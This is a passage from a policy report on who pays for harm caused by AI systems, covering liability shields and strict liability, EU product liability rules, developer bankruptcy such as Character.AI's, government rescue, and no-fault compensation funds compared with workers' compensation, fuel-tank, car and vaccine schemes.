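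The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, has written a similar rule for states to adopt. Its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would hold frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm and treat their work as an ultra-hazardous activity, like the use of explosives.

The proposals would have very different consequences for an attack like the one on Hugging Face:

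| Proposal | Could a developer in OpenAI's position owe damages? |
|---|---|
| RISE Act | The shield would not apply, because no licensed professional was using the model |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Yes, if the harm was not "critical"; if it was, only if the developer broke the shield's conditions or caused it intentionally or recklessly |
| Hawley-Murphy bill | Yes, if it had not taken reasonable measures to prevent hacking |
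| CLAIM Act draft | Yes, even if it had taken reasonable care |

In the first two rows, the victim would still need a claim under existing law, since a shield blocks claims and doesn't create any.

Strict liability also has drawbacks. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, warns that it might not work, could curtail open-source AI and might push AI companies into their customers' markets. A developer that lets anyone download its model can't monitor how people use it and may earn nothing from them, so it would struggle to bear unlimited liability. A developer that must pay for its customers' mistakes may prefer to sell legal or medical services itself so that it can control how its model is used.

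Courts could extend liability without a new law, but it seems uncertain whether they will. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) counts a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to harms such as wrongful death and mental distress. Law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least in some circumstances.

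Some bills also address contracts that shift the cost of harm. The Senate Judiciary Committee's text of Hawley's earlier *AI LEAD Act* has a title on "unconscionable liability limitations", meaning limits so unfair that a court should refuse to enforce them. According to the National Law Review, the bill would allow claims against deployers as well as developers, and a deployer could ask to leave the case if the developer was available and solvent. This would put the cost on the developer where possible, while letting victims pursue the deployer if the developer had gone bankrupt.

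A second model bill, from the Future of Life Institute (2026), would cancel business contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto others. It would also allow joint and several liability across developers, distributors and deployers, with each party's share based on its contribution to the harm. That would help victims get paid in full. But judging by what Currie and MacLeod found among doctors, it could make a small deployer less careful if it expects a rich developer to pay.

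### What the companies have asked for

Bessent accused AI companies of warning about extinction while asking the government for a liability shield. In the remarks Pringle quotes, Bessent doesn't say which company asked or what the shield would have covered. Pringle also reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have called for government safety rules, which would not necessarily limit what a developer owes after an accident.

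According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the $1 billion threshold in Anthropic's draft bill determines when the government could block a model. It is not a cap on liability. The model would have to be capable of causing at least $1 billion of damage, or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would present its evidence to a federal judge, who would decide whether to block it.

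The threshold would therefore limit the government's power to block a release, while victims' claims would depend on liability law. The government couldn't use this power to block a model that could cause $900 million of damage, but the threshold wouldn't exempt the developer from paying for that damage.

AI companies have also limited their liability by contract, but those limits bind only the customers who agree to them. Only a change in the law could cap a claim by a hospital that has never dealt with Anthropic or OpenAI.

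### The European Union's new rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so a developer can be liable for a defect even if it was not careless. The directive is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

The earlier directive allowed EU countries to cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items with the same defect. The new one removes that option. This matters for AI because a defect in one copy of a model is usually in every copy.

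Victims must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused their harm. But courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Both powers increase the share of harm a developer can expect to pay for.

The directive leaves some gaps in the incentive to prevent harm. In many EU countries, a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. This gives developers less reason to fund research that would make such defects discoverable. The directive also compensates only individuals, for losses such as injury, damage to private property and destroyed data, so a company in Hugging Face's position couldn't claim compensation under it.

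The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people sue under national negligence rules. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 after failing to find agreement, so businesses harmed by someone else's AI system will have to rely mainly on differing national negligence laws.

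## Bankruptcy and expected government rescue

A victim can win a lawsuit and still go unpaid, because bankruptcy limits what an injurer pays even where the law sets no limit. A developer with $2 billion of assets and no insurance has about as much to lose from a $10 billion accident as a richer developer with a $2 billion liability cap.

### How thin assets weaken care

Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem. A firm that could pay for all the harm h would choose the level of care x that minimises x + p(x)h. A firm whose assets y are smaller than h can lose only y, so it minimises

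x + p(x)y.

A firm takes less care the less its assets are worth relative to the harm it could cause, even when more care would reduce victims' losses by much more than it costs.

Such a firm also has little reason to buy liability insurance. Suppose a start-up with $50 million of assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm. Full cover, priced to match the expected harm, would cost about $10 million a year. Without insurance, the start-up's expected loss is only $500,000 a year, because it can lose no more than its $50 million and victims would bear the other $950 million. Trout argues that this is why only a legal requirement will get judgment-proof firms to insure.

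Rich companies can put themselves in a similar position. A parent company usually doesn't owe the debts of its subsidiaries. If a developer with $50 billion released a risky agent through a subsidiary with $20 million, victims might collect only the $20 million, unless they could show that the parent itself was at fault.

In 1990 the economist T. Randolph Beard pointed out that limited assets can also make precautions cheaper for a firm's owners. If a ruinous accident happens, victims take whatever the firm has left, so the owners would have lost the money spent on precautions anyway. If the firm starts with assets y and spends x on precautions, the owners expect to keep (1 − p(x))(y − x), where p(x) is the chance of a ruinous accident. A precaution that costs c therefore costs them only (1 − p)c, where p is that chance once the precaution is in place.

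This can even lead to too much care. Suppose a firm with $10 million has a 50% chance of causing a $12 million accident, and a $1.5 million precaution would lower the chance to 40%. The precaution prevents only $1.2 million of expected harm, so it isn't worth its cost to society. But the owners buy it because it gives them a 60% chance of keeping $8.5 million, worth $5.1 million on average, instead of a 50% chance of keeping $10 million, worth $5 million.

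Beard's point matters much less for rare catastrophes. When the chance of an accident is 1%, the owners' discount on care is also 1%. Trout adds that the discount applies only to precautions that cost money and make an accident less likely, not to measures that make it less severe.

Evidence from polluting industries supports the basic argument. Trout cites Ringleb and Wiggins's 1990 study of large, long-term hazards and Boomhower's 2019 study of oil drilling as strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect. Trout also reports that compulsory insurance improved outcomes in Boomhower's study. Pollution from an oil well is usually easy to trace to its operator, but harm from an AI system may not be easy to trace to its developer. In that case, requiring the developer to hold insurance would change less.

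The simple model also leaves out the future profits that owners lose when a firm fails. Trout describes work by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric that includes these profits. If lawsuits are the main threat to a firm's survival, the firm may take more care than one with unlimited assets would. If poor sales are the main threat, it takes even less care than the judgment-proof model predicts, because every dollar spent on safety brings bankruptcy closer. Some studies find that firms with low profit margins have less safe products or more workplace injuries, but tight budgets could cause this even if nobody at those firms was thinking about bankruptcy.

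### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI, whose app lets people chat with AI characters, faced both threats. On October 12, 2026, it filed for US Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself.

Character.AI's largest problem was the cost of computing. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures from the chief executive's court declaration, as reported by 404 Media. The company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. In a court filing, the company also named potential liabilities from lawsuits and its dealings with regulators as causes of its bankruptcy.

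Megan Garcia sued Character.ai in 2024, alleging that its platform was responsible for the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and other families also sued. According to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), the company agreed to settle five of the cases earlier that year. After the lawsuits began, it added pop-ups directing users to mental health resources and stopped users under 18 from having back-and-forth conversations with its bots.

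So a company with few assets still responded to pressure, although senators were also investigating it and its reputation was suffering. We cannot tell how much the threat of damages contributed, or whether a richer company would have acted sooner.

A bankruptcy filing generally pauses lawsuits against the company. People with injury claims join its other unsecured creditors, who share what remains after the company pays its secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy. Any liability insurance could add to what injured people receive.

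Character.AI reported assets of $50 million to $100 million, and Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50 million. On December 2, the company named the auction winners in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid over $32 million in cash and other consideration for the platform, and Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the intellectual property and certain other assets. The Smirks and Pangs bid includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

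The two sales would therefore raise about $45 million in cash. That is less than the company's debts, even before the costs of the bankruptcy, although the buyer may take over some of those debts. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023, and the winning bids total about 5% of that. A start-up's valuation may be a poor guide to how much victims could collect from it.

The company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims as far as the law allows, according to the court notice in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the judge approves those terms after a hearing scheduled for December 7 and 8, people with claims over past harm will generally have to seek payment from the sale proceeds, not from the new owner. They could still pursue anyone else who was legally responsible. Bot Mutiny reviewed early filings and found no explanation of how the lawsuits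 would be treated.

State attorneys general have asked the judge to keep certain sensitive data, and the models trained on it, out of the sale. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) supports a pause and notes that the Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies to destroy models built with improperly obtained data.

The threat of losing a model could make a developer more careful even if it has no money to pay damages. But a bankrupt developer that can't sell its models raises less for its creditors, including any injured users, so the remedy that does most to prevent harm may leave victims with less compensation.

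### What large developers could pay

Trout asks whether AI developers could survive a $20 billion judgment, roughly the most that private insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars in 2025, so Trout thought they could pay. Many start-ups could not pay that much. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge, because they might have needed to raise more money from investors just after a disaster. Both have grown enormously since then and could probably pay more now, although revenue already committed to computing would not be available to compensate victims.

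The table shows how much of a loss developers of different sizes could pay without insurance. The smallest developer is roughly the size of Character.AI when it filed, and the other figures are invented.

| Developer's assets | Share of a $100 million loss | Share of a $10 billion loss | Share of a $1 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $75 million | 75% | 0.75% | Less than 0.01% |
| $10 billion | 100% | 100% | 1% |
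| $400 billion | 100% | 100% | 40% |

In the earlier example, a firm would pay for the $60 million safety programme only if it bore more than 60% of the loss. By that standard, the two larger developers have enough at stake to prevent a $10 billion accident, but even the largest has too little at stake in a trillion-dollar disaster.

A developer's assets may also shrink just when victims need them. Much of a start-up's value lies in its algorithms, brand and staff, which are harder to turn into cash than data centres. Employees can also leave, and California doesn't enforce most agreements that would stop them from joining a competitor.

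Trout concludes that judgment-proofness is probably not the main reason large developers would take too little care. Trout thinks Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not act very differently if the law made their companies hold $20 billion in cash, because the race for market share matters more to them. This is an intuition rather than a finding, but it seems plausible for companies this rich.

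There is less reason to be reassured about small companies. A start-up could release a dangerous model for anyone to download, and a small deployer could connect an agent to a hospital's computers. Either could cause far more harm than its assets could cover.

### Why governments step in

Charity hazard occurs when people or companies take less care because they expect a government rescue or relief payment. Trout (2024) argues in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that governments cannot credibly promise to let a critical industry fail or to leave the victims of a major disaster without help.

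The difficulty is the same as in Kydland and Prescott's floodplain example. After a disaster, people need help immediately, while the benefit of refusing it, greater caution, comes later, perhaps under a different government.

Government aid to victims and a bailout of the company responsible affect different people's precautions. A hospital that expects disaster relief may keep fewer backups. The developer whose model caused the harm benefits from that relief only if it reduces what the developer owes, for example because the government pays the victims and does not recover the money from the developer. If the government instead pays the developer's bills and lets its shareholders keep their shares, it directly weakens the developer's incentive to prevent harm.

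Suppose a developer with $8 billion of assets faces the 2% yearly risk of a $10 billion accident. The $60 million safety programme, which halves the risk, saves it $80 million a year, so it runs the programme. If it expects a 50% chance that the government would cover its bill, the saving falls to $40 million and it drops the programme. It would do the same at any expected chance of rescue above 25%.

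There is some evidence that government support has this effect. The US government covers part of insurers' losses after a major terrorist attack, and Trout cites research suggesting that this support created moral hazard among insurers, compared with similar programmes in other rich countries. Trout also reports that concern about charity hazard led the United States to phase out a scheme in which the government covered part of nuclear operators' liability.

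But people can count on a rescue only if they think they might need one. Psychologists have found that people often treat very small risks as if they were zero, and Trout argues that managers do this too. A founder who is sure a model is safe won't be relying on a bailout, but the founder's lenders might be, and they would then have less reason to ask about safety before they lend.

### Deposit insurance and bank risk

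Deposit insurance promises to repay savers, up to a limit, if their bank fails. This prevents panics, because savers no longer need to rush to withdraw their money at the first bad rumour. But it also gives savers, who are in effect lending to the bank, little reason to care what the bank does with their money.

Suppose a bank has $10 million of its owners' money and $90 million of insured deposits. It can hold safe assets that will still be worth $100 million next year, or make risky loans that are equally likely to be worth $130 million or $60 million. The risky loans are worth less on average, at $95 million. But they leave the owners with $40 million if they succeed and nothing if they fail, an average of $20 million, compared with $10 million from the safe assets. The insurer covers the $30 million shortfall if the loans fail.

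A supervisor can change the owners' choice by making them put in more of their own money. If they had to supply $35 million of the $100 million, the risky loans would leave them with an average of $32.5 million, so they would prefer the safe assets. Their preference changes at $30 million. Supervisors can also inspect the loans, restrict what the bank may invest in and close it while the owners still have money at stake.

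American savings and loan associations, which mainly made home loans, show how much supervision can matter. The federal government insured their deposits from the 1930s, and for decades few of them failed. By the early 1980s, high interest rates had left many of them insolvent. Regulators let them stay open and relaxed the rules on capital and investments, and some used insured deposits to make large bets in the hope of recovering. Many collapsed, and taxpayers covered much of the loss. Looser supervision was not the only change, since Congress had also raised the limit on insured deposits in 1980. But insurance alone can't explain why the worst losses came half a century after it began.

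An AI supervisor could similarly require developers to hold assets or insurance in proportion to the harm they might cause. Evans and Gilpatric favour minimum asset requirements for firms in financial trouble. Trout objects that a higher minimum would bring more firms close to closing, when they have the least to spend on safety. The objection is strongest for a start-up already short of money, though that may also be the developer a supervisor would least want releasing a risky model.

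Supervising AI would also be harder than supervising banks. A bank examiner can estimate what a loan is worth from the borrower's finances and the record of similar loans, but nobody can be nearly as confident in an estimate of the chance that a new model will cause a disaster.

### Whether leading developers are too important to fail

A government might rescue a leading developer to protect its customers. If hospitals, banks and the armed forces rely on one company's models, a sudden shutdown would hurt many people who had nothing to do with the accident. The developer's failure might also frighten investors away from its competitors, much as one bank's collapse can start runs on others.

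Security is another reason for governments to step in. A bankruptcy sale is meant to raise money for creditors, and the highest bidder for a model with advanced hacking skills might be someone who shouldn't own it. Governments would also worry about a foreign rival acquiring the technology.

However, customers can often switch to another developer's model more easily than savers can recover money from a failed bank. A developer's service can also keep running through bankruptcy, as Character.AI's has so far, although a chatbot app is much easier to keep running than a model that a power grid depends on. The prospect of rescue would also reward developers for making themselves hard to replace. Lenders would charge them less interest because they expected the government to repay the loans, which would help these developers outgrow competitors without that protection.

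The customers' needs and the security risk are good reasons to keep a model running and secure, but much weaker reasons to protect the developer's shareholders. A government could take control of the company, keep the service going and leave the shareholders with nothing, which would preserve most of their incentive to avoid the accident. Lenders would also need to expect losses, or they would have little reason to monitor the company.

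Such a plan would be easier to follow if the government had decided on it before an accident. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's refusal to give AI companies a liability shield leaves open whether the government would rescue an AI company from bankruptcy.

### Harms too large for anyone to pay

Even governments could not pay for a disaster that threatened human survival, which Trout calls an extreme judgment-proof problem. Compensation would be impossible if the disaster killed everyone who might receive it, or destroyed the courts, insurers and banks needed to deliver it.

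Executives would die in such a disaster too, which gives them a strong personal reason to prevent it. But they would bear only a tiny part of the total loss, and a developer that expects a rival to take the same risk anyway may see little point in holding back.

Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts add punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, for smaller accidents that could have become uninsurable catastrophes. Suppose that for every 10,000 such accidents, one would grow into a $1 trillion disaster that nobody could pay for. A court could then add $100 million to the damages for each of the smaller ones. The developer would pay for the risk of catastrophe before a catastrophe made the damages impossible to collect.

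Trout raises several objections. Using punitive damages this way would be unprecedented in American law and might be unconstitutional. It may be hard to find smaller accidents that reliably indicate a larger danger, and courts' estimates of the connection would vary widely. Developers might also decide that good lawyers were a less risky investment than safety research.

Uncertainty about the estimates seems the most serious of these problems. If the true figure were one catastrophe in 1,000 accidents instead of one in 10,000, the extra damages should be $1 billion, and no court has the data to tell which figure is right. The proposal also does nothing about a catastrophe that happens without smaller accidents first, and a start-up with $50 million could not pay even the $100 million. Lawmakers can't rely on what a developer will owe after harms on this scale, so they have to act before the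 accident, by charging for the risk in advance, inspecting models or blocking a release.

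## Compensation funds that pay without proof of fault

A no-fault fund can compensate people harmed by AI even if the developer responsible has gone bankrupt or nobody can prove that it was careless. But developers may take less care once the fund pays for their accidents. How much less depends mainly on who finances the fund and whether contributors pay less as they become safer.

### Designing a fund

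Lawmakers have to decide who may claim from a fund and how much it will pay. *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) describes an early example, New Jersey's 1911 law on workplace accidents. If a worker died on the job, the employer had to pay the widow and children 45% of the worker's wage for up to 300 weeks, whoever was to blame. Set payments like these are quick to calculate but often fall short of the loss.

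Lawmakers also have to decide whether victims can still sue. If they can, most of the developer's legal risk remains, although some victims won't bother to sue once the fund has paid them. If they can't, the developer may owe nothing after an accident beyond its contribution to the fund.

Suppose ten developers of equal size each cause $50 million of harm a year, and a fund replaces lawsuits and pays for all of it. One developer could cut its harm to $30 million by spending $10 million a year on a safety measure. It is also considering doubling its deployment, which would double its harm without the measure.

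| Who pays for the fund | Developer's yearly saving from the safety measure | Extra contribution if it doubles deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers | None | None |
| Developers, in equal shares | $2 million | $5 million |
| Developers, in proportion to use of their models | $2 million | $50 million |
| Developers, in proportion to their own claims | $20 million | $50 million |

If developers contribute equal shares, as in a pool modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, nine-tenths of the $20 million saving would go to competitors, so the developer would skip the safety measure. It would also skip the measure under a levy on use, though the levy would make it pay for the harm from wider deployment. The measure is worth buying only if the developer's contributions are based on claims for harm caused by its own systems.

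Past compensation claims are a good guide to risk when accidents are frequent. But a developer that has never caused a $10 billion accident has no record showing how likely one is. A fund for catastrophes would therefore need to base contributions on inspections instead.

Four existing systems show how these choices work in practice:

| System | Who pays | Does the payer's cost depend on its own safety? | Can victims still sue? |
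|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' compensation | Employers, usually through insurance | Partly | Generally not their employer |
| Michigan's fuel-tank fund, until 1995 | Mostly fuel buyers, through a tax | No | Yes, but the fund paid the damages |
| No-fault car insurance | Drivers, through their own insurers | Only partly, because the victim's insurer pays | Usually only over serious injuries |
| US vaccine injury programme | Vaccine makers, through a tax on doses | No | Only in limited cases |

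### Workers' compensation

Before workers' compensation, an injured worker had to prove that the employer was negligent. Even then, the employer could escape liability by showing that the worker had been careless or had accepted the risk, or that a fellow worker had caused the accident. Families of workers killed on the job could expect about half a year's earnings on average. Between 1911 and 1921, 43 states adopted workers' compensation. In most of those states, it paid these families the equivalent of roughly two to eight years' earnings.

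Employers financed these payments, and those with more dangerous workplaces tended to pay higher premiums. That gave employers a reason to prevent accidents, but the larger payments gave workers less reason to be careful. The studies that Fishback and Kantor review suggest that the net effect on accidents differed between industries.

Chelius studied 26 states from 1900 to 1940 and found that workers' compensation reduced deaths from machinery. Buffum later reanalysed the data and found smaller reductions, which could have been due to chance. Fishback studied coal mining in 23 states from 1903 to 1930 and found that workers' compensation raised the rate of fatal accidents by 28%.

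Mine owners had a financial reason to improve safety, since insurers and state funds charged less for safer mines. But owners paid miners by the ton, so a miner could earn more by loading coal than by stopping to prop up the roof. Before no-fault compensation, a miner hurt while taking this risk would probably have received nothing. Supervision was also expensive, since a foreman might need a whole day to visit sixty men in a mine but only about two hours in a factory. Mine owners apparently found it cheaper to pay the extra claims than to supervise more closely.

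Fatal accidents in coal mining also rose by 20% under laws that still required workers to prove negligence but limited employers' defences. This suggests that the cause was the greater chance of compensation rather than the removal of the need to prove fault. Better reporting of deaths may also explain some of the increase.

The coal result limits the argument that a fund's financing determines its effect on prevention. Charging the right party works only if that party can prevent the accident at a reasonable cost. Likewise, charging developers the right amount wouldn't make businesses check the payments their AI agents make.

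More recent evidence suggests that workers' compensation reduces deaths at work. Viscusi and Moore (1989), in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, combined a 1982 household survey with data on workplace deaths. They estimate that death rates would have been more than 20% higher without workers' compensation, and conclude that the incentive from premiums outweighed any loss of care among workers. Fishback and Kantor report that most modern studies find more non-fatal injuries when benefits are higher, although workers may just be reporting more of them. The effect on deaths may be different because workers have a strong reason to avoid fatal risks whatever the benefits.

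A very large firm's workers' compensation premium depends entirely on its own claims, while a small firm mostly pays the average rate for its type of work, so premiums reflect safety more closely at large firms. In the model in *Workers' Compensation Insurance, Experience-Rating, and Occupational Injuries*, an increase in benefits therefore has a smaller effect on injuries at large firms than at small ones. If an AI fund based premiums on past claims, they would also reflect safety poorly at start-ups, whose records are too short to show whether they are safe.

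Firms can also cheat to lower their premiums. Makowsky and Bacon (2023) found evidence that employers widely classify workers under job titles that are safer than the work they actually do. A developer could likewise tell a fund that customers use its model mainly to summarise documents when many use it to move money.

Finally, the premium may cover only a small part of the harm. According to OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, employers pay only about 20% of the financial cost of workplace injuries and illnesses through workers' compensation (report reposted by the Teamsters, 2021). Workers, their families and taxpayers bear most of the rest. If employers had no other costs from injuries, they would pay for a precaution only when each dollar spent prevented at least $5 of harm, no matter how accurately insurers set the premium.

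### Michigan's fuel tanks

Petrol stations store fuel in underground tanks, which can corrode and leak into drinking water. US federal rules issued in 1988 required most tank owners to have at least $1 million of cover per leak, from an insurer or a state fund. Private insurance was scarce and expensive, so many states set up funds. An owner typically paid $100 a year per tank, whatever its condition, and a fuel tax of about a cent a gallon covered most of the funds' costs.

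By the mid-1990s, the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, so owners had to buy private insurance from July 1995. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in the two states before and after Michigan's change.

The private premiums depended heavily on the tank's age and construction. One insurer's base prices in 2004 ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. At those prices, an owner who replaced three 25-year-old tanks a year early would save about $3,300 in premiums, more than the $2,700 or so that Yin and colleagues estimate it would cost, mainly in interest. Under the state fund, the owner would have had the same cost but saved nothing on premiums.

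| State | Leaks per 100 sites per year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites per year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | 3.95 |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | 2.42 |

Leaks fell in both states, partly because new federal standards were forcing owners to upgrade or close old tanks. But Michigan's rate fell by about 1.5 leaks per 100 sites more than the other state's. Yin and colleagues calculate that this extra reduction amounted to more than 3,000 avoided leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in clean-up costs.

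Michigan started with more leaks and older tanks, so it may have had more room to improve. If its leak rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached about 3.5 per 100 sites. By that comparison, the switch prevented about 2,000 leaks, which is still a large effect.

About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from sites that stayed open. The other half came from closures. A similar proportion of sites closed in each state, but those that closed in Michigan had been more likely to leak than those that closed in Illinois. Risk-based premiums thus seem to have led some owners to operate more safely and pushed some of the most dangerous tanks out of use.

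Yin and colleagues think the result is unlikely to reflect owners hiding leaks to avoid higher premiums, because owners faced fines of $11,000 a day for failing to report a suspected leak and inspectors checked the ground whenever a tank closed.

The study is the best evidence here that financing affects prevention, although Michigan changed two things at once. Premiums began to vary with risk, and owners began to pay for cover that fuel buyers had mostly paid for. The second change alone could have led owners to keep fewer tanks, and Michigan sites that stayed open did cut their number of tanks by 16%, while the number barely changed in Illinois. Yin and colleagues call for similar studies of the nine states that later closed their funds.

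State funds could have kept flat fees and refused to pay for tanks that broke the federal standards. But an official at the Environmental Protection Agency told Yin and colleagues that administrators were often reluctant to refuse payment. Owners and legislators saw the money as an entitlement, and refusing to pay would have left the pollution in the ground. An AI fund would face similar pressure if it refused to pay for accidents caused by developers that broke its safety rules, because the victims would suffer most. It would do better to pay the victims and charge those developers more.

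Victims also depend on a fund having enough money. North Carolina's environmental agency reported that in 2005 the state was directing clean-up at only 153 of its 2,680 high-risk sites because its tank fund was short of cash (North Carolina DEQ, 2005). Slides from NEIWPCC (2025), a water pollution commission in the north-eastern United States, show that several state funds have been raising their fees. Higher fees make it easier to pay claims, but they reward owners of safe tanks only if safer tanks are charged less.

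### No-fault car insurance

Normally, a careless driver's liability insurer pays the people that driver injures. Under no-fault car insurance, each driver's own insurer pays for that driver's injuries, and most no-fault laws limit lawsuits. If one driver runs a red light and injures another, the injured driver's insurer pays the medical bills, so the careless driver's insurer has less reason to raise that driver's premium.

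Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, estimate that no-fault limits on lawsuits raised traffic deaths by about 6%. They used data from every US state between 1970 and 1998. Many states made insurance compulsory when they adopted no-fault rules, so Cohen and Dehejia separated the two effects by comparing no-fault states with states that only required insurance.

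The paper also found that deaths rose by about 2% for every percentage point by which compulsory insurance reduced the share of uninsured drivers. That seems implausibly large, because it means insuring one more driver in every hundred would raise total deaths by 2%. This is a reason to treat the paper's estimates with some caution.

Studies disagree on whether no-fault car insurance laws increase traffic deaths. Landes found in 1982 that they did, but Zador and Lund used a longer run of data and found the opposite. Two other studies, one by Kochanowski and Young and one by Derrig and colleagues, found no significant effect. *The Incentive Effects of No Fault Automobile Insurance*, by Cummins, Phillips and Weiss, covers 1982 to 1994 and links no-fault laws to more deaths, after accounting for the possibility that a state's accident rate affected whether it adopted them.

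Canadian provinces with no-fault car insurance can be compared because some abolished injury lawsuits while others only restricted them. Ghazal (2008), in *Three Essays on Insurance*, estimates that no-fault insurance raised fatal accidents by about 6.3% in Quebec and Manitoba, where injured people could not sue at all. The increase was 4.1% in Saskatchewan, where they could sue over losses above a set amount. Ghazal found no significant effect in Ontario, which allowed lawsuits over sufficiently serious injuries. We would expect this pattern if drivers took less care when they were less likely to be sued, but four provinces are too few to settle the matter.

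The evidence leans towards US no-fault laws causing a small increase in crash deaths, but it is much less settled than the evidence on fuel tanks. An increase would be a little surprising, because the family of someone killed in a crash can usually still sue in no-fault states. For the laws to increase deaths, drivers would have to become less careful in general because minor crashes cost them less.

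No-fault insurance also failed to deliver the savings its supporters expected. A RAND study reported in Insurance Journal (2010) found that injury costs under no-fault were 12% higher than under ordinary accident law in 1987 and 73% higher by 2004, after medical claims had risen sharply. Removing disputes about fault doesn't make compensation cheap if the fund has little control over what people claim.

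An AI scheme modelled on no-fault car insurance could weaken developers' incentives considerably. If every business had to insure itself against its AI agents' mistakes and couldn't sue the developer, their premiums would pay for the developer's errors. The developer would bear a cost only if customers noticed that its agents were expensive to insure and switched to a competitor's.

### Vaccine injuries

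Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986, after lawsuits had led some manufacturers to stop making vaccines. People injured by a covered vaccine must generally apply to the programme before suing the manufacturer. The law also shields manufacturers from claims over unavoidable side effects if they made the vaccine properly and gave adequate warnings. According to Haykel, the programme has paid out more than $4 billion.

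A tax on each dose finances the payments. The tax depends on how many diseases the vaccine protects against, so a manufacturer pays the same tax per dose even if its version causes fewer injuries. By the logic of the fuel-tank case, manufacturers should have too little reason to make vaccines safer.

However, a manufacturer can't sell a vaccine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration has reviewed its safety evidence and licensed it. The agency also inspects factories and can suspend a licence. Regulation therefore supplies much of the pressure that the levy doesn't. The programme's record can't show whether the flat levy made manufacturers less careful, because licensing would have kept many unsafe vaccines off the market anyway.

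If an AI compensation fund copied the levy and the liability shield but not the licensing, it would leave out the part that does most to prevent harm. US developers don't generally need a licence to release a model, and regulators have no test of a model's safety as well established as a clinical trial.

The case for public support is also weaker for AI than for vaccines, which protect even unvaccinated people by slowing the spread of disease. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) treats as an open question whether governments should use public money to cover private technological risks that don't bring a clear public benefit of this kind.

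### Proposals for AI funds

Under the no-fault approach that Haykel calls the net, a fund would pay set amounts for particular kinds of harm from AI agents, such as unauthorised purchases or business disruption. The industry would finance the fund, but Haykel doesn't propose a formula for contributions, so it is unclear whether a safer developer would pay less.

Haykel warns that the safest developers might leave a voluntary fund. Suppose five developers each cause $20 million of harm a year, five others each cause $80 million, and each of the ten pays $50 million a year into the fund. A safe developer that expects lawsuits to cost it $20 million a year would save money by leaving. If all five safe developers left, the others would have to pay $80 million each. Compulsory membership would keep the safe developers in the fund, but they would still subsidise their riskier competitors. If contributions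 matched risk, the safe developers would have no reason to leave.

A fund can't match contributions to risk without data, and there is little data on AI agents because they are so new and have so many uses. Haykel suggests a federal programme for reporting incidents and small trials of no-fault compensation. One trial might cover unauthorised transactions by financial agents above a minimum amount. These losses are easy to measure and happen often enough to show which developers' agents cause them.

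Some of Haykel's options would keep part of the legal pressure on developers. A fund could handle smaller losses and leave severe ones to the courts, as many no-fault car insurance laws do. It could also pay victims immediately, then recover the money from the developer, as the US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund does with polluters. Under the second option, even if regular contributions were flat, a safer developer would pay less because it would have fewer payments to reimburse.

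Haykel also raises the possibility of giving developers immunity if they accept outside audits and join a no-fault fund. If contributions were flat, the audits would have to provide nearly all the pressure for safety, much as licensing does for vaccines.

Tran considers harm that crosses borders. A company in South-East Asia might build a medical chatbot on an open model from a US developer, and the chatbot might give a patient bad advice. The patient would know where to find the local company, but the law on the US developer's responsibility is unsettled. An international fund could pay the patient without anyone first having to decide which country's courts should hear the case.

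Tran examines pooled funds and strict liability as possible parts of an international system but deliberately doesn't propose a specific design, which leaves open who would pay and whether a safer developer would pay less. Tran suggests that governments might have to act as insurers of last resort for catastrophes beyond what private insurers can cover. If national governments financed a pooled fund, a developer would save nothing by becoming safer unless its own government charged it according to risk. Governments competing to lead in AI might be reluctant to do that.

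### Proving that AI caused an injury

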